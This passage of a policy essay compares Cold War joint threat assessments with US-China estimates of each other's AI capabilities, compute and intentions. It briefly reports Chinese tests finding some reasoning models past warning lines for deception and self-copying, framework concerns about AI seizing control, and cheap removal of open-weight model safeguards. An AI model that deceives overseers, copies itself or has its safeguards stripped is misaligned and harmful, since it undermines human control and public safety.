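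Baliga and Sjöström use the Anglo-German naval race as an example of talk that failed. In 1912 Winston Churchill, who was in charge of the Admiralty, proposed a "naval holiday", a year in which neither country would start new battleships. They describe this as the approach of a sincere dove, willing to hold back unless the other side seemed hawkish, and Germany responded as a hawk. In 1935 Germany seemed more accommodating and signed an agreement limiting its fleet to 35% of Britain's, but Hitler did not intend to keep it. These episodes illustrate the types of government in the model but do not test it, since we can label the sincere and insincere doves only because we know what they did next.

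### Visits to biological laboratories

In the early 1990s the United States, Britain and Russia let each other's experts into laboratories. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly built a vast programme. A senior Soviet scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described it, and in January 1991 American and British experts visited four Soviet institutes. They left more suspicious, because some of the equipment made little sense for the medical research their hosts described.

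A Soviet team visited American sites that December. One member, Ken Alibek, was a senior official in the Soviet programme and had believed that the United States had one too. By his own account, the trip convinced him that it did not, but officials in Moscow kept to their position and still wanted a report saying that it did. He defected the following year.

In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the Soviet biological weapons programme had continued and ordered an end to offensive work. That September the Russian, American and British governments agreed to allow visits to non-military sites, and teams went to several in each other's countries over the next two years. The governments could not agree on rules for visiting military laboratories, which worried the Americans and British most, and the arrangement lapsed in the mid-1990s. The US government still accuses Russia of running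 an offensive programme.

Russia cut its biological work sharply, but the visits were probably not the main cause. Defectors had given Western governments enough detail to press Moscow in private, and the Soviet economic collapse had left little money for laboratories. Biological weapons also come close to Coe and Vaynman's worst case for inspection. A fermenter can make vaccines or anthrax, and visitors may learn about a country's defences or a drug company's trade secrets. Staff can clean up a laboratory in days, so an empty, spotless one could mean that Russia had stopped or that it had prepared for the visit.

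## Joint assessments of threats from third parties

The laboratory visits of the 1990s stalled because they required each government to reveal its own secrets. Rivals can avoid much of this difficulty by studying a third party instead. Between 1998 and 2013, Americans and Russians tried this in several ways. Experts wrote joint studies of Iran's missiles and of nuclear terrorism, officials compared their estimates of Iran and North Korea, and the two governments planned a shared centre to watch for missile launches.

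### Twelve scientists on Iran

In 2007 the United States was planning to put ten missile interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic to defend against long-range missiles that Iran might build. Russia replied that Iran was many years away from such a missile, and that the interceptors could therefore only be meant for Russia.

That year the EastWest Institute, a think tank that brings rival countries together, held a meeting of sixteen Americans and Russians in Moscow. They could not agree about Iran's intentions, according to the institute's *Iran's Nuclear and Missile Potential*, and decided that scientists from both countries should start with the narrower question of what Iran could build and how soon.

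Six experts from each country took part, led by David Holloway of Stanford University and Leonid Ryabikhin of a Russian scientists' committee on arms control. The teams worked separately and in joint meetings for more than a year and published their report in May 2009. The table gives their main estimates.

| What Iran might build | Joint estimate |
|---|---|
| A simple nuclear device | 1 to 3 years after deciding to build one |
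| A missile able to carry 1,000 kg over 2,000 km | 6 to 8 years |
| An advanced intermediate-range missile or an ICBM | At least 10 to 15 years without outside help |

According to Fox News (2015), the experts also agreed that they could not tell whether Iran had decided to make a bomb, although by February 2009 it had produced about a tonne of low-enriched uranium, enough for one bomb with further work.

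The U.S. and Russian teams went beyond assessing Iran and concluded that the planned missile defences would not work dependably and that it did "not make sense" to deploy them, as quoted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *U.S.-Russia Joint Threat Assessment On Iran* (2009). This was the Russian government's position, and the American scientists who signed the assessment were not typical of Washington, so the teams did not represent both sides of the argument even though they came from rival countries. Two of the Americans, Philip Coyle and Theodore Postol, were outspoken critics of missile defence, according to Satellite Today's *New Report By Russian And U.S. Analysts Sees No Iranian Nuke-Tipped ICBM* (2009). Postol had already joined Russians in arguing that the interceptors could threaten Russian ICBMs.

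Patrick O'Reilly, the general in charge of American missile defence, told Congress that the report relied on "a lot of assumptions that are not accurate". Three outside experts also published a critique. It differed from the report mainly on how much foreign help Iran had received and how much it still needed, according to Arms Control Wonk's *More Debate Re* (2009). The EastWest Institute posted the critique and a reply online, which governments working from secret intelligence could hardly have done.

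The forecast has held up well on ICBMs. In 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran could have a militarily viable ICBM by 2035 if it decided to pursue one, according to the Congressional Research Service. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in February that this estimate had not changed, although President Trump had just told Congress that Iran was working on missiles that would soon reach the United States. The scientists may have been right partly because Iran did not try to build one. By 2018 its leaders had pledged to limit their missiles to a range of 2,000 km.

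### The same data, different threats

In July 2009 Presidents Obama and Medvedev told their governments' experts to analyse missile threats together. Arms Control Wonk (2009) noted that their statement mentioned missile defence only in its title. The presidents had agreed to discuss other countries' missiles but left out the interceptors they disagreed about.

Scoop's *U.S.-Russia Joint Threat Assessment Talks* (2010) reproduces a leaked State Department cable about the second round of these talks, in December 2009. The delegations spent a day comparing their estimates of Iran and North Korea. Their evidence included flight tests, photographs Iran had posted online, video of a North Korean parade and Iran's attempts to buy aluminium abroad.

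They largely agreed about short-range missiles. They also agreed that Iran had pushed its rocket to the limit to launch a 26 kg satellite that February. They disagreed more about missiles with longer ranges.

| Question | American delegation | Russian delegation |
|---|---|---|
| How far can Iran's improved Shahab-3 missile fly? | 2,000 km with a 600 kg warhead | 1,600 to 1,700 km with a warhead of about 250 kg |
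| When could Iran field a two-stage solid-fuel missile? | Perhaps within a year, in small numbers | In 5 to 6 years |
| Did North Korea sell Iran a missile called the BM-25? | Yes | No evidence that the missile exists |
| Could Iran build an ICBM? | Yes, by several routes | Not within 10 years |

More evidence could have settled some of these questions. The Russians asked for pictures of the BM-25 in Iran, for example, and the Americans had none but promised to bring more information to the next round. Sharing was still limited. The Russian delegation gave the Americans no paper copies of its main presentations. Rival governments can study a third country without revealing their own weapons to each other, but they may still expose their sources. Each side had to consider that its evidence about Iran might reveal how it spied on Iran.

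The American and Russian delegations disagreed about what counts as a threat, and more evidence would not have settled the question. "Based on common data, we have different perceptions," said Vann Van Diepen, the chief American delegate. Vladimir Yermakov of the Russian foreign ministry proposed that a threat requires both the capability and the intention to attack. The Russians saw no Iranian intention to attack the United States or Russia, so they classed Iran as a "missile challenge", which did not justify missile defences. The two sides could therefore have agreed on the range of every Iranian missile and still disagreed about whether to build defences. The scientists had made progress by setting intentions aside, but the officials could not, because they had to decide what to do about Iran.

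The delegations also disagreed about which countries to study. The Russians brought up Pakistan, where they said 120,000 to 130,000 people worked in the nuclear and missile programmes or guarded them. Van Diepen replied that this mostly concerned nuclear materials and belonged in other channels.

The Russians hoped to finish a joint document by the end of 2010. That November, at a summit in Lisbon, Russia and the members of NATO declared that they had "agreed on a joint ballistic missile threat assessment", but their statement included no estimates (The White House, *NATO-Russia Council Joint Statement*). NATO's secretary general, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, told reporters that the most significant thing about the agreed list of security challenges was "what's not on the list: each other". When a Russian journalist asked about differences over Iran, he said it was natural for countries in different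 places to assess the threat differently (NATO, 2010). Russia's military doctrine of the same year ranked NATO first among the main external military dangers, according to an opinion article in The Moscow Times.

### Why the missile defence dispute continued

A lower estimate of Iran's long-range missile threat eased the US-Russian dispute over missile defence for a while. In September 2009 the Obama administration replaced the planned missile defence sites in Poland and the Czech Republic with slower, shorter-range interceptors. These would be deployed in four phases, first on ships and later in Romania and Poland. The White House said Iran was developing an ICBM more slowly than expected and shorter-range missiles faster. Russian officials praised the change, and at the 2010 NATO summit in Lisbon they agreed to discuss cooperating on missile defence.

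It is hard to say how much the scientists contributed to the decision. James Jones, Obama's national security adviser, had promoted their study before he joined the government, and in February 2009 he heard its main conclusions. But the White House cited its own intelligence agencies, and when the report came out, Congress was already considering a Pentagon budget request with too little money to start building the old system. Pifer (2012) adds in *Missile Defense in Europe* that officials no doubt realised the new plan would look less threatening to Russia.

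In spring 2011 Russia began demanding a legal guarantee that the new defences would not be directed against its missiles, with limits on the number, speed and location of the interceptors. The Obama administration offered a written political assurance but could not offer a treaty, because Senate Republicans opposed any limits on missile defence. The two sides were still deadlocked in 2012.

By then the United States and Russia were arguing about whether American interceptors could stop Russian missiles, which no estimate of Iran's missiles could settle. Russian ICBMs heading for the United States would fly roughly north, so an interceptor fired from Poland would have to chase them. The physicist Dean Wilkening, one of the critics of the 2009 Iran report, calculated that interceptors based in or around Europe could not catch them at speeds below about 5 km per second. The interceptors in the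 first three phases were slower than that, but the one planned for 2020 would reportedly reach 5 to 5.5 km per second. A leading Russian missile designer called the danger "absolutely far-fetched". Others feared later phases, and Dmitry Rogozin, a deputy prime minister, warned that a fourth, fifth and sixth might follow the first three.

Agreement about Iran may even have made the interceptors look more suspicious. The United States had an innocent reason to build defences against an Iranian ICBM if Iran was going to have one soon. But if both sides accepted that such a missile was at least ten years away, Moscow could ask again whom the interceptors were for. Each government therefore had an interest in a particular estimate of Iran, even though the assessment was not about either of them.

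Some Russian motives had nothing to do with Iran or interceptor speed. Pifer mentions Moscow's dislike of American bases in countries that had recently joined NATO, the defence ministry's chance to use the dispute to win money for new weapons, and a wish to wait for the 2012 American election.

New findings about Iran were also fairly unlikely to change the American plans. In December 2010, to help get an arms control treaty through the Senate, Obama promised to deploy all four phases. Pifer suggested telling Russia that the United States might slow or cancel the fastest interceptor if Iran made no significant progress towards a longer-range missile. He also wanted regular conferences to close the gap between the two countries' estimates. Under these proposals, a joint finding that Iran was making little progress could have changed what the United States built.

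### A warning centre that did not open

The United States and Russia began trying to share information about missile launches in 1998, when Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to exchange early-warning data. They feared that one side might mistake a harmless launch for an attack and fire back.

As the year 2000 approached, both countries also worried that computers would misread the date and produce false alarms. Eighteen Russian military personnel joined their American counterparts at a temporary centre on an air force base in Colorado to watch for missiles. The centre worked well, according to the Clinton Library, and in June 2000 Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to set up a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. Its purpose was to reduce the danger of "a false missile attack warning", according to The American Presidency Project's *Russia-United States Memorandum of Agreement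 on Establishment of a Joint Center* (2000). The two countries would continuously share information from their warning systems, almost in real time.

Even this arrangement risked revealing secrets, since the data could show how well each country's satellites and radars worked. Cole (2000), in *Strategic Weapons*, reported that neither side would identify the source of its data and that each might send a degraded version of some of it. He expected the centre to open in about a year, but the two governments were still trying to set it up in 2010, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia, U.S. Working on Joint Launch Notification* (2010).

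The temporary centre had one task, a fixed date and hosts who already had the equipment, and it succeeded. It is the clearest example of a shared assessment that could reduce danger without slowing an arms race. If the permanent centre had opened, it might have prevented an accidental war, but it would have given neither country a reason to build fewer missiles.

### Nuclear terrorism

Nuclear terrorism was an easier subject, because terrorists had attacked both countries and neither wanted them to get a nuclear bomb. In June 2011 Harvard's Belfer Center and the Russian Academy of Sciences' Institute for U.S. and Canadian Studies released *The U.S.-Russia Joint Threat Assessment on Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2011). Its seven authors included a former head of intelligence at the US Department of Energy and a former chief of staff of Russia's nuclear missile forces. Retired generals and intelligence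 officers endorsed it, including former heads of both countries' military intelligence agencies.

The authors examined an enemy of each country. Al-Qaeda had tried to buy stolen nuclear material and recruit experts, while groups from Russia's North Caucasus had scouted nuclear weapon storage sites and planned to seize a nuclear submarine. They acknowledged large gaps in what anyone knew about al-Qaeda's activities. They concluded that a skilled group could plausibly build a crude bomb if it obtained the material, so the best defence was to prevent its theft.

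This conclusion also concerned the two countries themselves, which together held about 90% of the world's nuclear weapons and weapons-grade material. Gard notes that shortly after the report came out, Obama renewed a national emergency, first declared in 2000, over the risk that thieves might steal Russian material. Rivals can describe a terrorist threat together more easily than they can show each other how well they guard their warheads, and the report listed secrecy among the barriers to cooperation, along with complacency and political disputes.

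The two countries also differed on how to respond to the danger they both recognised. According to Defense One's *New Report Says Russia, U.S. Must Do More to Prevent Nuclear Terrorism* (2013), former officials from both countries practised handling a nuclear terrorism crisis in Moscow in 2011 and found significant differences between the two sides. The two institutes published joint recommendations in 2013. These efforts may have made theft less likely, but they mainly concerned how well the two countries guarded their weapons, regardless of the size of their arsenals.

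### AI in the hands of criminals and terrorists

American and Chinese experts have proposed something similar for AI. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track II dialogue, an unofficial series of talks between experts and former officials. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Kyle Chan argues that cheap, capable models could help small groups attack power grids and banks or make biological weapons. He wants the two countries to agree on common safeguards, so that criminals cannot switch to the less restricted country's models. He also wants them to share information about people who have tried to misuse AI, and to set up an emergency line in case a group makes its attack on one country look like the work of the other.

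Three members of the dialogue responded to Chan. Qi Haotian supports small, practical steps but insists that they leave room for economic development. Zheng Lefeng thinks the two countries see this threat in much the same way, which makes it a better subject for cooperation than military affairs. Zheng says the aim is "not to constrain each other's AI development". Michael O'Hanlon doubts that such measures will be enough while the great powers use the same technologies against each other.

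Zheng draws lessons from the nuclear non-proliferation system but warns that AI is much cheaper and easier to spread than nuclear weapons. The nuclear precedent also shows that rivals can cooperate against proliferation while still racing each other. Washington and Moscow worked together for decades to keep the bomb from other countries while building thousands of new weapons of their own.

Some of Chan's proposals would reveal little about either country's strength. A warning that a criminal group is using AI to write malicious software exposes few national secrets, and an emergency line would disclose even less than the warning centre. A joint estimate of how much AI could help someone make a biological weapon would be harder. Experts would have to test the most capable models, nearly all of which come from American and Chinese companies, and the results would show each government what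 the other country's models could do. In this respect AI misuse is more like nuclear terrorism than like Iran's missiles, because the rivals themselves own the dangerous material.

That connection also gives a joint study of AI misuse a better chance of affecting the race. Competition between Washington and Moscow did not make Iran's missiles more dangerous, but competition in AI could well make terrorists more dangerous if companies rush to release powerful models with safeguards that people in either country can get around. In the RAND game, this would increase the shared harm from racing, and a large enough increase would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

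Chan's proposed safeguards would apply to models that companies release to the public. A laboratory could follow all of them and still race to build more capable systems, and a government could exempt the systems it uses itself. Zheng's and Qi's conditions have similar limits. An agreement on these terms would probably delay some releases without slowing research inside the laboratories.

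## What the United States and China estimate about each other's AI

American and Chinese institutions already study each other's AI without a joint assessment. Chinese researchers have long experimented with American models, and the leading Chinese developers publish many of their systems as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Washington therefore has much better evidence about Chinese AI than it had about Soviet missiles in 1957. Still, estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI range from near parity to most of a year.

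### How far behind are Chinese models?

The main official American estimate comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models. In May 2026, it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the best American models (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months. Both had tested the same model, so the difference came mainly from the choice of tests.

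CAISI treats AI models like students sitting an exam. Each model has a capability, each task has a difficulty, and

chance of solving a task = 1 / (1 + exp(difficulty − capability)).

CAISI estimates the model capabilities and task difficulties that best fit the test results, then scores the models on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so if DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. The American model closest to DeepSeek V4 was GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier. The table shows how much the gap depends on the test.

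| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 97% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles, not public (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language, not public (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% (estimated from a sample) |

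The two models look almost equal on well-known mathematics and science questions, but both score close to the maximum, so these questions barely distinguish a better model from a worse one. Developers may also have trained their models on similar questions. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and some of the tests were not public, so its estimate is probably more reliable than DeepSeek's.

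Keeping the test secret prevents developers from cheating, but Beijing cannot rerun a test it has never seen, which makes the result harder for it to accept. Beijing also has reasons to distrust CAISI, which belongs to the Department of Commerce, the department that restricts chip sales to China. When CAISI evaluated earlier DeepSeek models in 2025, its parent agency, NIST, published a statement in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that "American AI dominates".

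Other estimates use different measures. Epoch AI, an American research group, combines many tests into one index. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gave a range in a report that Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) translated for Chinese readers. DeepSeek's researchers made a private estimate in October, according to reporting by The Information summarised in Parekh's *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026).

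Some analysts measure the gap as a percentage instead. Caixin Global (2026) reports a figure from Stanford University's AI Index, and ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports one from Bloomberg Intelligence. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, gives its estimate in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

| Estimate | Date | Gap between the best US and Chinese models |
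|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's published tests | April 2026 | About 2 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek's researchers, in private | October 2026 | 3 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Average since 2023 | 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CNAS | 2026 | 3 to 12 months |
| Stanford AI Index | April 2026 | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6%, down from 9% in May |
| China Daily | October 2026 | About 3% |

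The percentages are hard to interpret. Stanford's figure for the spring was less than a third of Bloomberg's for May. A 3% gap on one test also doesn't imply a similar gap on others, since CAISI found the same two models 3 points apart in mathematics and 39 points apart in hacking.

A lag in months is easier to understand, but scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that it depends on how analysts treat the time between releases. Suppose an American company releases a model in January that scores 100 and another in July that scores 120, and a Chinese company releases one in October that scores 110. Analysts could defensibly put the lag at nine, three or six months. The Chinese model beats the American model released nine months earlier but not the one released three months earlier, and a straight line between the two American scores reaches 110 in April,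 six months earlier.

Every public estimate also leaves out unreleased models. The American lead could be larger than it looks, because American companies have withheld some of their strongest systems. Chinese companies may be withholding models too, and outsiders can't easily tell.

### An estimate that aged in two months

Estimates of hacking ability can go out of date quickly. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models yet. A week later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rated it well below the best American models. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. In a test based on 41 real flaws in browser software, K3 never gained full control of its target, while the best models did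 so for about 20 of the flaws.

By September, an American developer had reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company also known as Z.AI, could build complete cyber attacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. In a report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity.

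A Chinese model that matches an American one after five months is only slightly ahead of a six-month schedule. But anyone could now download a model with these abilities, and the committees note that removing its safeguards would cost only a few thousand dollars in computing.

### What Chinese developers say

Chinese AI leaders have often been more cautious than the Chinese press. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) described their doubts in January. That month Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, gave at most a 20% chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years.

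These statements aren't neutral evidence, because a Chinese company that wants customers or investors has a reason to look strong, and one that wants to keep renting American chips has a reason to look harmless. The private estimate by DeepSeek's researchers is especially useful because they had little reason to mislead each other, and it is fairly close to Epoch AI's. Well-informed people in both countries seem to differ by only a few months in their estimates of the capability gap, much less than one would expect from the public argument.

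### Computing power

Computing power is easier to estimate from satellite images than a model's abilities are. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied satellite images of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. AI chips produce a lot of heat, so they used the rooftop cooling equipment to estimate how much power the computers inside could draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips and a combined capacity of 286 megawatts.

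The researchers then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside Horinger. They estimated that it had about 113,000 working chips, equivalent to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100, a common unit for comparing computing power. That is about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Their estimates range from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2.

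Comparing two sites is not the same as comparing two countries, and national comparisons give very different answers:

- In Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, China has over 24 gigawatts of data centres and the United States will have 56 by the end of 2026. That gives China about 43% of the American figure, but it includes data centres that do ordinary computing.
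- In Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Huawei produces about 25 times less computing power than Nvidia, or 4%. That leaves out other Chinese chipmakers and the Nvidia chips that China already has.

Everlyn and her colleagues also mention that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15.

Satellites over China also miss the chips that Chinese companies use elsewhere. Moonshot got most of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, according to Parekh, and those chips were vital in training Kimi K3. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses computing power unless the companies that rent it out have to identify their customers. Smuggling adds uncertainty, although it probably wouldn't close the gap in chip production. Huawei is short of the fast memory that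 AI chips need, and Epoch AI calculates that smuggling in ten times its domestic supply of that memory in 2028 would still leave Huawei's output at about 11% of Nvidia's.

### Learning from the rival's answers

Chinese models are only months behind American ones despite this shortage of chips, and the two sides disagree about why. Much of the argument is about distillation, training a model on the answers of a more capable one. In AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, an American official says Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

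The risk to the United States of slowing down depends on which side of this dispute is right. If Chinese companies rely on the outputs of American models to train their own, they would probably slow down when American companies did, and Washington would risk less than China's lag of a few months suggests. If they could have advanced as fast without those models, the United States could lose its lead within a year by slowing down alone.

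OpenAI and Anthropic began blocking distillation much more aggressively in September 2026. This tests a prediction by DeepSeek's researchers, who thought the gap could widen to nine months if distillation became impossible. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI has delayed its next flagship model, partly because the safeguards were working. But an American rule restricting Chinese access to chips in foreign data centres took effect on 19 November, and Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access completely. If Chinese progress slows in 2027, it will be difficult to tell how much of the slowdown came from the limits on distillation and how much from the limits on chips.

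### The dangers each side describes

Expert documents from the United States and China describe surprisingly similar dangers from AI. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published an *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024. It listed the possibility of AI acquiring resources, copying itself and trying to take control from humans. A revised version in September 2025 made preventing loss of control one of its principles.

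TC260 now sorts AI risks into those within the technology, those from its use and those from its wider effects on society. The International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses similar groups, namely malfunctions, misuse and systemic risks. Xiao (2026) suggests using the report's groups to organise official talks in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Xiao is deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which runs the Track II dialogue with Brookings.

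Chinese researchers have also measured some of these dangers. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published tests of 18 models. For each danger, it set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for unacceptable risk. None of the models crossed a red line. The table compares its findings with those of the second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026.

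| Danger | Shanghai AI Laboratory, July 2025 | International AI Safety Report, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line | Several companies added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices |
| Cyber attacks | No model had crossed the yellow line | AI can find software flaws and write malicious code |
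| Manipulating people | Most models had crossed the yellow line | In experiments, AI can change people's beliefs as well as human writers can |
| Loss of control | Most models were below the yellow line for deception and copying themselves, but some reasoning models had crossed it | Current systems lack the necessary abilities but are improving in relevant areas |

The two agree most closely on biological weapons, where neither could show that current models were safe. They also agree that loss of control is a serious possibility for future systems. The Shanghai result on cyber attacks is out of date, because a year later Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts.

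Such documents show that scientists in both countries take the same dangers seriously. Like the Bletchley Declaration, they don't show how either government would weigh those dangers against losing to its rival.

### The same words with different meanings

American and Chinese officials also use some words differently. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety, as in preventing accidents, and security, as in defending against enemies. A Chinese call for AI *anquan* can therefore cover a system that escapes control, a foreign cyberattack and content that the Communist Party considers dangerous.

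Xiao notes that the Trump administration's June 2026 orders on AI also put safety inside a national security framework. In July, Xi Jinping urged countries to make AI "secure and controllable". In Chinese technology policy, that phrase has long also meant equipment that foreign suppliers cannot cut off or tamper with, though American safety researchers might take it to be only about AI that disobeys people.

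American and Chinese standards conflict most directly on censorship. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. CAISI counts censorship as a shortcoming, but Chinese rules require developers to keep politically forbidden content out of their services, so a Chinese regulator could fail a model for the openness that CAISI rewards.

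Many American assessments also address a narrower danger than the one in the race models. The hacking tests measure what a Chinese model could help someone do to American networks. As with the power of the hydrogen bomb, agreeing on that ability gives neither government much reason to slow down. CISS and Brookings have published three reports on AI terminology, which may help experts avoid misunderstanding each other but cannot resolve a disagreement about whose security is at stake.

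### Is China racing towards superhuman AI?

The widest disagreement is about intentions. Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, argues in a CISS collection that the United States treats AGI as the ultimate goal and relies on a few large companies to reach it. China, he says, builds computing networks and spreads AI through factories and public services, and its strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*).

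In April 2023 the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase is the usual Chinese translation of "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", such as a chatbot that can do many ordinary tasks. So an American analyst could read it as evidence of a race to AGI, while a Chinese official could honestly deny that China is racing.

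Chinese companies are more direct. The chief executive of DeepSeek and a co-founder of Z.AI have both discussed AGI in public, and Z.AI's delayed flagship model has about 3 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. These plans are hard to reconcile with the view that China is interested only in useful applications, but the doubts Rendall and colleagues raised, mentioned earlier, concern the state, not companies.

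China's current behaviour is also a poor guide to what it wants. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the Chinese focus on other kinds of progress to constraints on the industry as well as to Beijing's policies. Outside observers would struggle to tell whether China prefers cheap, practical AI or lacks the chips for anything bigger. They could tell only if China obtained more chips, which Washington is trying to prevent.

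The House committees conclude that Beijing is giving away open-weight models to make the rest of the world dependent on Chinese technology. They cite state support for companies that are losing money and an instruction from China's cabinet to build an open-source system with "international influence." Commercial competition could also explain the free models, since newcomers often offer low prices to win customers from established companies. Some Chinese developers have already begun to require large commercial users to sign separate agreements.

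Qi Haotian, the member of the Track II dialogue who favoured small practical steps, is more pessimistic about military AI in the CISS collection. He writes that each country fears falling behind and responds to the other's deployments by spending as much or more, so both could "win the race but lose security". He considers this worse than a security dilemma because both governments want to use AI to shift the balance of power in their favour. If he is right, an honest exchange about military intentions would alarm both governments.

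### How the estimates have fed policy

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed close to the best American systems on many tests and seemed to have cost much less to build. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, and President Trump called the release a wake-up call. Some Americans concluded that export controls had failed, while others thought they needed to be tighter because chips were now the main American advantage.

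The US government had test results that could have informed the debate over DeepSeek's R1. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested the model within a week, but the results "languish[ed] internally for months" while Commerce Department leaders hesitated. This resembles the missile gap, when the public was more alarmed than officials' information justified, although nobody has shown that publishing the R1 results would have changed policy.

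Later events suggest that American policy does not depend closely on the size of the gap. In 2025 Lutnick said that DeepSeek was far behind, and concluded that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and that the United States had to secure its lead. In November 2026 the House committees found that Chinese models were close to the frontier and reached much the same conclusion, calling for an American alternative and penalties for distillation.

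Both sides of the export-control debate can also cite a gap between the two countries. The Council on Foreign Relations has argued for keeping the controls because China is far behind in making chips. It estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Critics can reply that Chinese models have come within months of American ones despite the controls.

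Kimi K3 set off another round of alarm. Its early results worried both Silicon Valley and Washington, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) wrote that American AI policy was at a crossroads. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, although the British and American testers had found within a week of K3's release that it was well behind at hacking.

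Estimates are only part of the cause. American companies want to stop competitors from using their models' answers, and in July Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators that some distillation might be theft of intellectual property. The November rule on foreign data centres closes a gap in older chip controls, so its supporters would probably have wanted it whether the lag was three months or nine. Politicians in Washington also gain little from appearing relaxed about China.

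Suspicion has shaped decisions on the Chinese side too. Xiao writes that Alibaba banned its employees from using Anthropic's Claude after China's national database of software flaws reported what it called a backdoor in the model. Xiao also notes that some in Washington saw the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai as a Chinese answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains. The Chinese introduction to the CNAS report on Huxiu describes American talk of security threats as lobbying to hold China back.

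Xiao blames the United States for wanting to discuss shared dangers while adding sanctions, and China for asking for serious technical talks without publicly saying what it wants from them.

These reactions could also make future estimates less accurate. CAISI could run DeepSeek V4 itself because DeepSeek had published the model. According to the House committees, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced systems. If Beijing restricts access, American analysts will have to rely more on leaks, company announcements and pictures of cooling towers.

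## Proposals for joint US–China assessments of AI

Governments that cannot learn enough from each other's published models can try asking each other for information. In 2026 the United States and China resumed official talks on AI after a two-year gap, and researchers in both countries have proposed ways to share more information.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Knight and Singer's *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), the talks failed because Washington sent technical experts to discuss risks, while Beijing sent diplomats more concerned with foreign policy and chip controls. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the talks partly as a way to stabilize the overall relationship. Later in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed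 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the American administration changed, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

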